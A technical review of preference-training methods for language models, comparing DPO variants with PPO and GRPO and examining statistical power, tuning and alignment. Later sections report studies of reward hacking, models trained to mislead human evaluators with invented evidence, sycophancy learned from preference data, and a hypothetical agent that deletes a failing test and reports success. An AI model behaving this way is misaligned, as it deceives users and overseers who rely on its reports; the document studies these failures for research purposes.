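These results also conflict with Zhang et al.'s emphasis on a separate reward model, because Ultra-DPO beat PPO and GRPO without one. But not every form of self-labelling helped. When He et al. ran a separate round of DPO on new responses labelled by the implicit reward, the win rate fell from 84.9% to 82.9%. A similar procedure had raised the win rate in Zhang et al.'s experiment.

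### Is there always a gap?

He and colleagues trained three losses on both fixed pairs and new responses. One of them, SimPO, resembles DPO but has no reference model. For the online versions, a reward model that had learned from the same preference data supplied the labels. The win rates are against the SFT model, with length control on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | HH-RLHF, fixed | HH-RLHF, new | AlpacaEval 2, fixed | AlpacaEval 2, new |
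|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 74.0% |

Training on new responses lowered the win rate slightly on HH-RLHF and raised it slightly on AlpacaEval 2. PPO and GRPO were in the same range, with PPO at 80.9% on HH-RLHF and 72.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO at 81.6% and 73.3%. A separate reward model scored the online versions higher on HH-RLHF for all three losses. Still, the changes in win rate were far smaller than the 23-point difference between offline and online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues found on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. He and colleagues also found DPO ahead of GRPO at low KL divergence, whereas Tang and colleagues had generally found online training ahead at every level of KL divergence.

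Tuning may account for some of the disagreement, since He and colleagues searched over several values of $\beta$ and the learning rate for each method. The source of the reward model may matter more. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model that another developer had trained on other preference data, so its judgements of new responses carried information that the fixed pairs might not contain. In the Tang, Zhang and He studies, the reward model was trained only on the preference data that offline training also used. Comparing offline training with an online method that uses a strong outside reward model therefore measures the combined effect of fresher responses and more supervision.

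The reference model is another possible confounder. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it along with the generating model in some of their DPO runs. An offline run doesn't update the generating model, so its reference model stays fixed too. If updating the reference model helps by itself, as *Humanline* suggests, it may account for some of the benefit that seems to come from fresh responses.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying whether the responses are fixed or new, whether the labels come from a judge trained only on the original pairs or from an outside judge, and whether the reference model is fixed or moving. Each of the eight combinations would need to be tuned separately and evaluated at several KL divergences. Zhang and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it varies only the responses and the training signal, and it uses one small model.

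## Do the rankings hold across seeds, model sizes and tasks?

Most comparisons of training methods use one model size and train each method once. The ranking might change with a larger model, a different task or a different seed (the number that sets the random order of the training data). *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested all three in about 240 training runs. In the most striking result, SimPO, a variant of DPO, went from the worst preference method on a small model to the best on a larger one, but that reversal depends on how a program extracted the models' answers. Rankings do change with the task and the training settings, though. Many published differences between methods are also too small for their test sets to detect.

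### What SimPO changes

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed DPO's reference model and used the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. They also required the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

A model tends to generate responses with a high average log-probability, so SimPO optimizes that quantity directly. After DPO training, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's in four settings. Meng and colleagues tuned the other variants they tested too, and found that many did no better than DPO.

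### Four model sizes and two ways to mark an answer

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and tested them on 1,319 others from the same set. The methods included KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SGRPO, a version of GRPO. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching takes the last number in the response. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

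| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

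The 3B starting model scored 10.7% under strict matching, a third of the 1.5B model's score, because it rarely used the expected format. Under flexible matching it scored 62.9%. SFT raised its strict score by about 7 points but lowered its flexible score to 44.3%, so whether training appears to have helped this model depends on the scoring method.

At 1.5B, SimPO is last among the four preference methods under both strict and flexible matching. At 7B, it leads under strict matching but comes fourth of five under flexible matching, behind the other three preference methods, so its rise from worst to best depends on strict matching. Its strict score at 7B reflects an ability to follow the required format, which users often need, rather than better mathematics.

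Under both kinds of matching, SFT did better than DPO at 1.5B and worse at 7B. But SFT used the dataset's correct solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own attempts. The value of each kind of data could change with model size, so the reversal may not come from the loss functions.

Li also ran SimPO with unsuitable settings. The paper lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, but Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. To reach a margin of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5, which means its tokens must be about 148 times as probable on average. With $\beta = 2.5$, they need to be only about 1.2 times as probable. SimPO's poor results on small models are therefore weak evidence against the method.

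Two other conditions changed with model size. The 0.5B models had no worked examples in the prompt, while the 1.5B and 7B models had eight. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar strict scores, but those scores mostly measured format, so LoRA may still have affected the mathematics results at 7B.

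### Prompt noise and seed noise

A score can vary because of the prompts in the test, the answers the model happens to sample, and the training run that produced the model. Wang (2025) calls the first source data noise and illustrates it in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. A different 100 questions could easily reverse their order, even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question. Retraining the models and testing them on the same questions would not reveal this.

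More prompts can't remove seed noise either. If $v$ is the variance of the difference between two methods from prompt to prompt, $n$ the number of prompts, $s$ the standard deviation between training runs and $m$ the number of runs per method, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{m}}.$$

With $s = 2$ points and one run per method, the standard error is at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the test has.

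Li found that a software fault had hidden the seed noise. The component that shuffled the training data always used seed 0, so DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three supposedly different seeds. After the fix, it scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO fell from 43.4% to between 36.9% and 41.1%. The ranking at 1.5B stayed the same, but Li didn't rerun the 7B models, so each 7B score comes from one training run. SimPO's strict lead of 2.0 points over DPO at 7B could be seed noise, since two DPO runs at 3B differed by 4.0 points.

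Seed noise can also be small, so each study has to measure its own. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), three DPO runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Some papers report several seeds without retraining the models. The five seeds in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only how the finished models sampled their answers.

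### Did any variant beat DPO?

In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5B parameters. DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%; it adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. Only SimPO, at 38.2%, differed significantly from DPO.

ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has a p-value of 0.013, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 1.3% of the time if the methods were equally good. This would be significant in a single test at the 5% level, but with 19 independent tests at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and gives a threshold of 0.0026, which ORPO's lead does not meet.

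*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies two less strict corrections across every pair of models. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/19, the next against 0.05/18, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among results called significant, and here it would test the second-smallest p-value against 0.0053. ORPO's result is not significant under either method.

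Although ORPO's lead over DPO fails the test, the data are compatible with a large improvement. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the ordinary 95% interval for that lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, and the Bonferroni-corrected interval runs from about −2 to 10.

Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but this seems far too optimistic. The typical standard deviation between runs was 2.2 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 76 runs per method without correction and 143 with Bonferroni correction. Five runs could reliably detect a difference of about 5.4 points at best. The seeds are also in doubt, because 12 of the 20 methods finished all five runs with the same training loss, although every method's accuracy varied.

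No variant proved better than plain DPO, so the experiment supports using DPO as a default. However, some losses differed by far more than the roughly one point Li estimated. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, and at 1.5B, a version of GRPO that works on whole responses scored 18 points below SGRPO, which works on tokens.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Suppose a judge compares two models directly on $n$ prompts, with no ties. If the models are equally good, the win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To get such a result 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. A true lead of $\delta$ over 50% therefore needs

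$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.4}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, is just large enough to detect a 55% win rate. A test with 160 prompts, as in NVIDIA's comparison, can reliably detect only win rates of about 61% or higher.

Many studies instead compare each model with the same fixed opponent. Miller's paired test, which uses the difference on each prompt, can then detect smaller gaps. Suppose both models beat the opponent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and both lose on another 400. Model A alone wins on 120 prompts, and Model B alone wins on 80, so their win rates are 52% and 48%. Treating the win rates as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, so the 4-point gap is 1.8 standard errors. The paired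 standard error is 1.4 points, which makes the gap 2.8 standard errors.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares three or more models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests for differences among all of them at once. With only two models, this analysis is equivalent to the paired test.

Sampling more answers to each prompt also helps detect smaller gaps. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

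Even with pairing, some published differences are far too small to detect reliably. Yang and colleagues report that their method beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2, at 25.15% against 24.60%. If the two models' results had a 0.5 correlation across prompts, detecting a true gap of that size would take about 49,000 prompts. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports MT-Bench scores of 8.03 for its method and 8.01 for DPO, but does not treat this as a difference.

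### Does the choice of method matter on other tasks?

In Li's tests of five methods at 1.5B parameters, the best and worst scores on GSM8K differed by 19.3 points. The same models differed by 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 0.47 points on the average of three general reasoning tests. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training.

A simpler explanation is that training on school mathematics barely affected the other abilities. On the general tests, the trained models averaged 59.0% to 59.5%, and the untrained model scored 59.3%. If no method changed a score much, the methods had little chance to differ. Researchers have to train models on competition mathematics or chat to find out whether the choice of method matters for those tasks.

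Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, did this for two tasks that depend on people's preferences. They compared 17 methods in more than 3,500 runs, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. One task was summarising posts from Reddit. The other used the HH-RLHF dialogues. A 7-billion-parameter model judged the best version of each method against the SFT model on 200 prompts:

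| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

IPO tied with DPO on summaries but barely beat the SFT model in dialogue. The standard error of each win rate is about 3.5 points, so prompt noise alone is unlikely to explain IPO's 18-point drop, but it could explain the differences among the top three methods. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so its good results don't show that offline training works as well as online training.

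Their judge was right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 55% would be measured as 52%, and detecting it would take 4,900 prompts instead of 784. Even a model that was always better would then have a measured win rate of only about 70%. GRPO's measured win rate of 75% suggests that the judge made fewer errors on these responses or was biased towards the trained models.

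Chat results disagree even when researchers follow a similar recipe. Meng and colleagues and Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, both fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraChat dataset and then trained it on UltraFeedback. The table sets their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 beside Li's accuracy on GSM8K:

| Method | Chat, Meng and colleagues | Chat, Qu and colleagues | Mathematics, Li |
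|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 | 50.5 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 | 52.4 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 | 53.9 |

ORPO has the highest score in mathematics and the lowest in both chat columns. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, it scored below the SFT model, at 6.4% against 6.8%. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 3.8 points in 2024 to 0.5 in 2026, and with Qwen3 8B, SimPO scored 0.4 points below DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried 16 settings for SimPO and found that it averaged about one point below DPO across 11 tests, including IFEval.

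New variants often look best in the papers that introduce them. In *AlphaPO* (2025), AlphaPO scored 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, ahead of SimPO at 42.1% and DPO at 39.2%, but it came 19th of 20 in Li's experiment. The change of task may explain the drop. Differences in tuning may also explain it, because a method's developers know how to set it up and have a reason to keep adjusting it.

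### The best settings change with model size

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters for DPO alone. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at different learning rates and values of $\beta$, then tested them on four chat benchmarks and seven others. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, while DPO would beat the SFT model in 73.3%. Models trained with the worst settings performed worse than the SFT model.

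Nine settings were tested on all the models. On chat, the rankings of these settings had a correlation of 0.70 between the two smallest models and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three largest. Every correlation between a small and a large model was negative, so settings that worked well at 1.7 billion parameters tended to work badly at 4 billion. Each setting had only one training run, so seed noise affects the individual correlations, but the split between small and large models is consistent.

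Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method at every model size, which could also explain why the rankings change with size. If the best learning rate changes with size in a different way for each method, a fixed rate will favour one method on small models and another on large ones.

The best settings also depended on the preference data. For the 8B and 14B models, the setting that did best on one dataset was the worst of the nine on another.

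### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fair comparison, every method has the same starting model, data, labels, tuning effort, compute and rule for choosing a checkpoint.

Equal tuning effort means searching equally hard for good settings for each method, and the settings found usually differ between methods. Spangher and colleagues searched three values of each of three settings for every method. Even an equal search can favour some methods. For PPO, they varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not the batch size, which made a large difference to PPO in Xu and colleagues' coding tests. On both tasks, DPO did best at the lowest learning rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better.

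Choosing the best of many settings also inflates the result, because the winning score is partly luck. If 16 settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Testing every setting on the same prompts makes the errors more alike and reduces this bias. The bias roughly cancels between methods if each is tested with the same number of settings, but not if a new method gets 16 and the baseline gets one. Choosing the setting on one group of prompts and reporting the score on another avoids the bias.

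Every method also needs the same rule for when to stop training, and validation loss is a poor one. When Mahadik and colleagues chose DPO settings by validation loss, the chat results were on average 62% of the way from those of the best setting to those of the worst.

Studies can't easily give online and offline methods both equal data and equal compute. With the same prompts, an online method uses more compute. At 1.5B parameters, for example, Li's SGRPO run took 2.8 GPU hours and the DPO run took 0.33. With the same compute, researchers can train an offline method on more data or try more settings. A study can report both comparisons, since some developers are short of labels and others are short of GPUs.

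Short trial runs reduce the compute needed for a fair search. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. Researchers could drop the weakest settings at that point and use the saved compute to train the best ones with several seeds.

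## Do higher scores mean better alignment?

Even a perfectly fair comparison shows only which method scores higher on the chosen test. Whether the winning model is also better aligned depends on what the test measures, and researchers use "alignment" for at least four different things:

| Kind of alignment | Usual test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness as rated | Win rates and judge's scores, as on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench | Errors the judge doesn't notice |
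| Truthfulness | Questions with known answers | False claims in open-ended text |
| Harmlessness | Share of dangerous requests the model refuses or handles safely | Needless refusal of harmless requests |
| Behaviour when no one is checking | Tasks in which the model could cheat or exceed its permissions | Models that recognise the test |

Most comparisons of offline methods with PPO belong in the first row, but a model that does well in one row can do badly in another. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 2.5 points on truthfulness. NVIDIA's raters did not consider truthfulness in their judgements.

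### The score can rise while quality falls

Overoptimisation is hard to measure with human raters because tracking true quality throughout training takes a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. They used it to label preference data for training proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by picking the best of $n$ responses, and tracked the gold model's score.

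The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and a larger $b$ means an earlier and steeper decline. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak on the best-of-$n$ curve, and at about 7.4 times on the PPO curve.

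For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. PPO moved much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, so KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not how much each method has optimized against the reward model.

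Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. PPO's KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Two causes, among several, explain why gains in the gold score shrink and then reverse as the proxy score rises. The first is noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy is then expected to be only one point above average on the gold score. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but never reverses it. The reversal probably comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always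 better in that data, the policy may learn to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

Collecting new labels during training should help with the second cause. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a retrained reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to PPO's gold score. At the distance where the gold score peaks for a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

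### DPO peaks and declines too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but a model trained with it also gets worse if training goes too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested three pairwise losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of $\beta$ for each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

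For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while that of the largest model trained with IPO barely fell. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these curves well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence that the cause is the same as in PPO.

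Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. In 2026, He and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ranking accuracy and win rate. Adding a length penalty changed the win-rate curve but didn't prevent the decline, so DPO was exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that the preference data leave unconstrained. In Xu and colleagues' three-response example, this problem arose only if one response's probability reached zero, but two contradictory labels can also cause it. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both the same probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives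 each 1% and puts 98% on a response nobody has judged. Contradictory labels must be common, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

### Does offline training avoid reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what the score is meant to measure. Offline training prevents one form of it, because the policy can't try new responses during training and keep those that a reward model overrates. Other forms are still possible, and they differ between methods.

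Filtering and RWR can pick out responses that the reward model overrated, but only from those in the dataset. With a few responses per prompt, this selection is mild. Picking the best of four gives a KL divergence of 0.64, compared with about 10 at the far end of Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ experiment. Best-of-$n$ doesn't train the policy, yet it still overoptimised in that experiment when $n$ was large enough, which shows that it is the mild selection that protects filtering and RWR.

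A model trained with DPO can drift towards responses that nobody has judged. One remedy is to penalise unfamiliar responses. In the version of DPO from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), this penalty amounts to adding an SFT loss on responses from a baseline policy, which can represent the dataset. Online methods can instead encourage unfamiliar responses, because they can get feedback on them.

Reward conditioning is the least certain case. It can depend on requesting rewards outside the usual range of the data, as in NVIDIA's comparison. Gao and colleagues didn't study Decision Transformers, but they suggested measuring the gold score the model achieves for each proxy score it is conditioned on. If the gold score fell as the requested score rose, conditioning would be overoptimising too.

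### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, but both can become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

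In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, the win rate at first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and dropped only later. A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses therefore isn't in itself a sign of failure, and its effect depends on which other responses become more likely.

Razin and colleagues showed that preference training can shift probability from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning, even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

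The explanation lies in how language models represent words. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis:

| Token | Vector | Change in score from preferring "No" to "Never" |
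|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 |
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is the more negative word. "No" gains two points relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" also gains two points relative to "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for each pair. If $h_c$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen response and $h_r$ is the sum over the rejected one, the score is

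$$h_c \cdot h_r - \|h_c\|^2.$$

In one test, models were trained on groups of 512 response pairs with different similarity scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell more for groups with higher scores and rose for groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the falls.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set. A judge model classified the responses, and refusals counted as better than answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

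DPO on these pairs lowered refusal rates, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such pairs teach the model which refusal is better, but not that refusing is better than complying. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal can also lower the probability of the other. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained only on pairs in which both answers were harmful.

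Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT loss also prevented the drop, but the refusal rate rose less. The drop had occurred even though the model wrote its own training pairs, so starting with on-policy data was not enough to make DPO safe. An online method might have sampled the new harmful answers and penalised them, but the experiment didn't include one.

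### More convincing without being more correct

People can also approve of answers for the wrong reasons. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, it tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

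People then had three minutes to judge each story answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
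| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

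Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, and in their check with GPT-4o, about 87% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

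They repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer Llama model and full stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing information again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study.

In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original authors write that many training frameworks shorten texts, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check it. The second point is reasonable, but the original paper didn't describe the restriction and presented the set-up as standard practice.

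The critique weakens the story results much more than the programming results. About 30% of the programming problems were cut off during training, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiments are good evidence that PPO rewards persuasion when the reward can't measure factual accuracy, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested only PPO, so the experiments also don't show whether offline methods do better.

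### Does preference training make models sycophantic?

Preference training may encourage sycophancy, because people often like answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how biased comparisons can produce a biased reward model, which then makes the policy more sycophantic, but it calls the existing evidence for this "mostly observational". Two other papers from 2026 tested models at successive stages of training and came to different conclusions.

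In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study first answered correctly. A simulated user then told the model it was wrong. DPO increased how often Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer, from 12% of the time after SFT to 32%.

Olmo's sycophancy came from the models that wrote the responses in its preference data, though nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them rewarded giving in. For half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone raised Olmo's sycophancy rate to 35%. Reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%, so Olmo was learning the difference between the two models'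 responses.

Six other losses that use good and bad examples, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so filtering would probably transfer less of this hidden trait than DPO. However, Olmo 3's developers found that SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's benchmark scores.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models and found that most sycophancy was already present after SFT. Their tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer, agrees with the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent:

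| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoning correct answers | Olmo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoning correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
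| Agreeing with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protecting self-image | Olmo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protecting self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. A neutral score on the opinion test would be 50%, so all three models already agreed with users far too often before preference training.

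The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers and made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to. Olmo's increase was 20 points in one paper and 3.3 in the other, probably because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used open questions about mathematics and medicine, with four levels of pushback, some of which included invented citations. The SFT model already gave in about 60% of the time on this test.

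Blank and colleagues' experiments also show why the result varies between models. When they kept the starting model and loss the same but replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs from the large and small Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the model's rate of giving in. Whether DPO increased sycophancy therefore depended on the preference data.

Yang and colleagues' finding doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. Other language models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that appears at the SFT stage may have come from that training.

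### When the labels include safety

Preference training can still improve alignment, and it tends to improve the qualities that the labels reliably distinguish. On SafeRLHF, whose labels cover safety, both DPO and PPO made models much safer when they had suitable data. Razin and colleagues also raised refusal rates with DPO once most pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, and Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when the reward measured accuracy.

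A high refusal rate isn't enough for good alignment, though, as Xu and colleagues' overcautious PPO model showed. Razin and colleagues trained their models only to refuse, so their best refusal rates don't show whether the models would still answer harmless questions. A second test could check this with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

### What laboratories test before release

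Leading laboratories now also test for behaviour that preference metrics can't detect, such as deception and a failure to stay within authorised tasks.

A win rate is weak evidence of whether a model deceives users or goes beyond its task, because the judge sees only the response. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails a test. The agent deletes the test and reports that the program now passes. A judge who reads only this report may prefer it to an honest account of a partial fix. Evaluators have to check what the agent did to catch the deception, and they have to give it an opportunity to go beyond its task to test whether it will.

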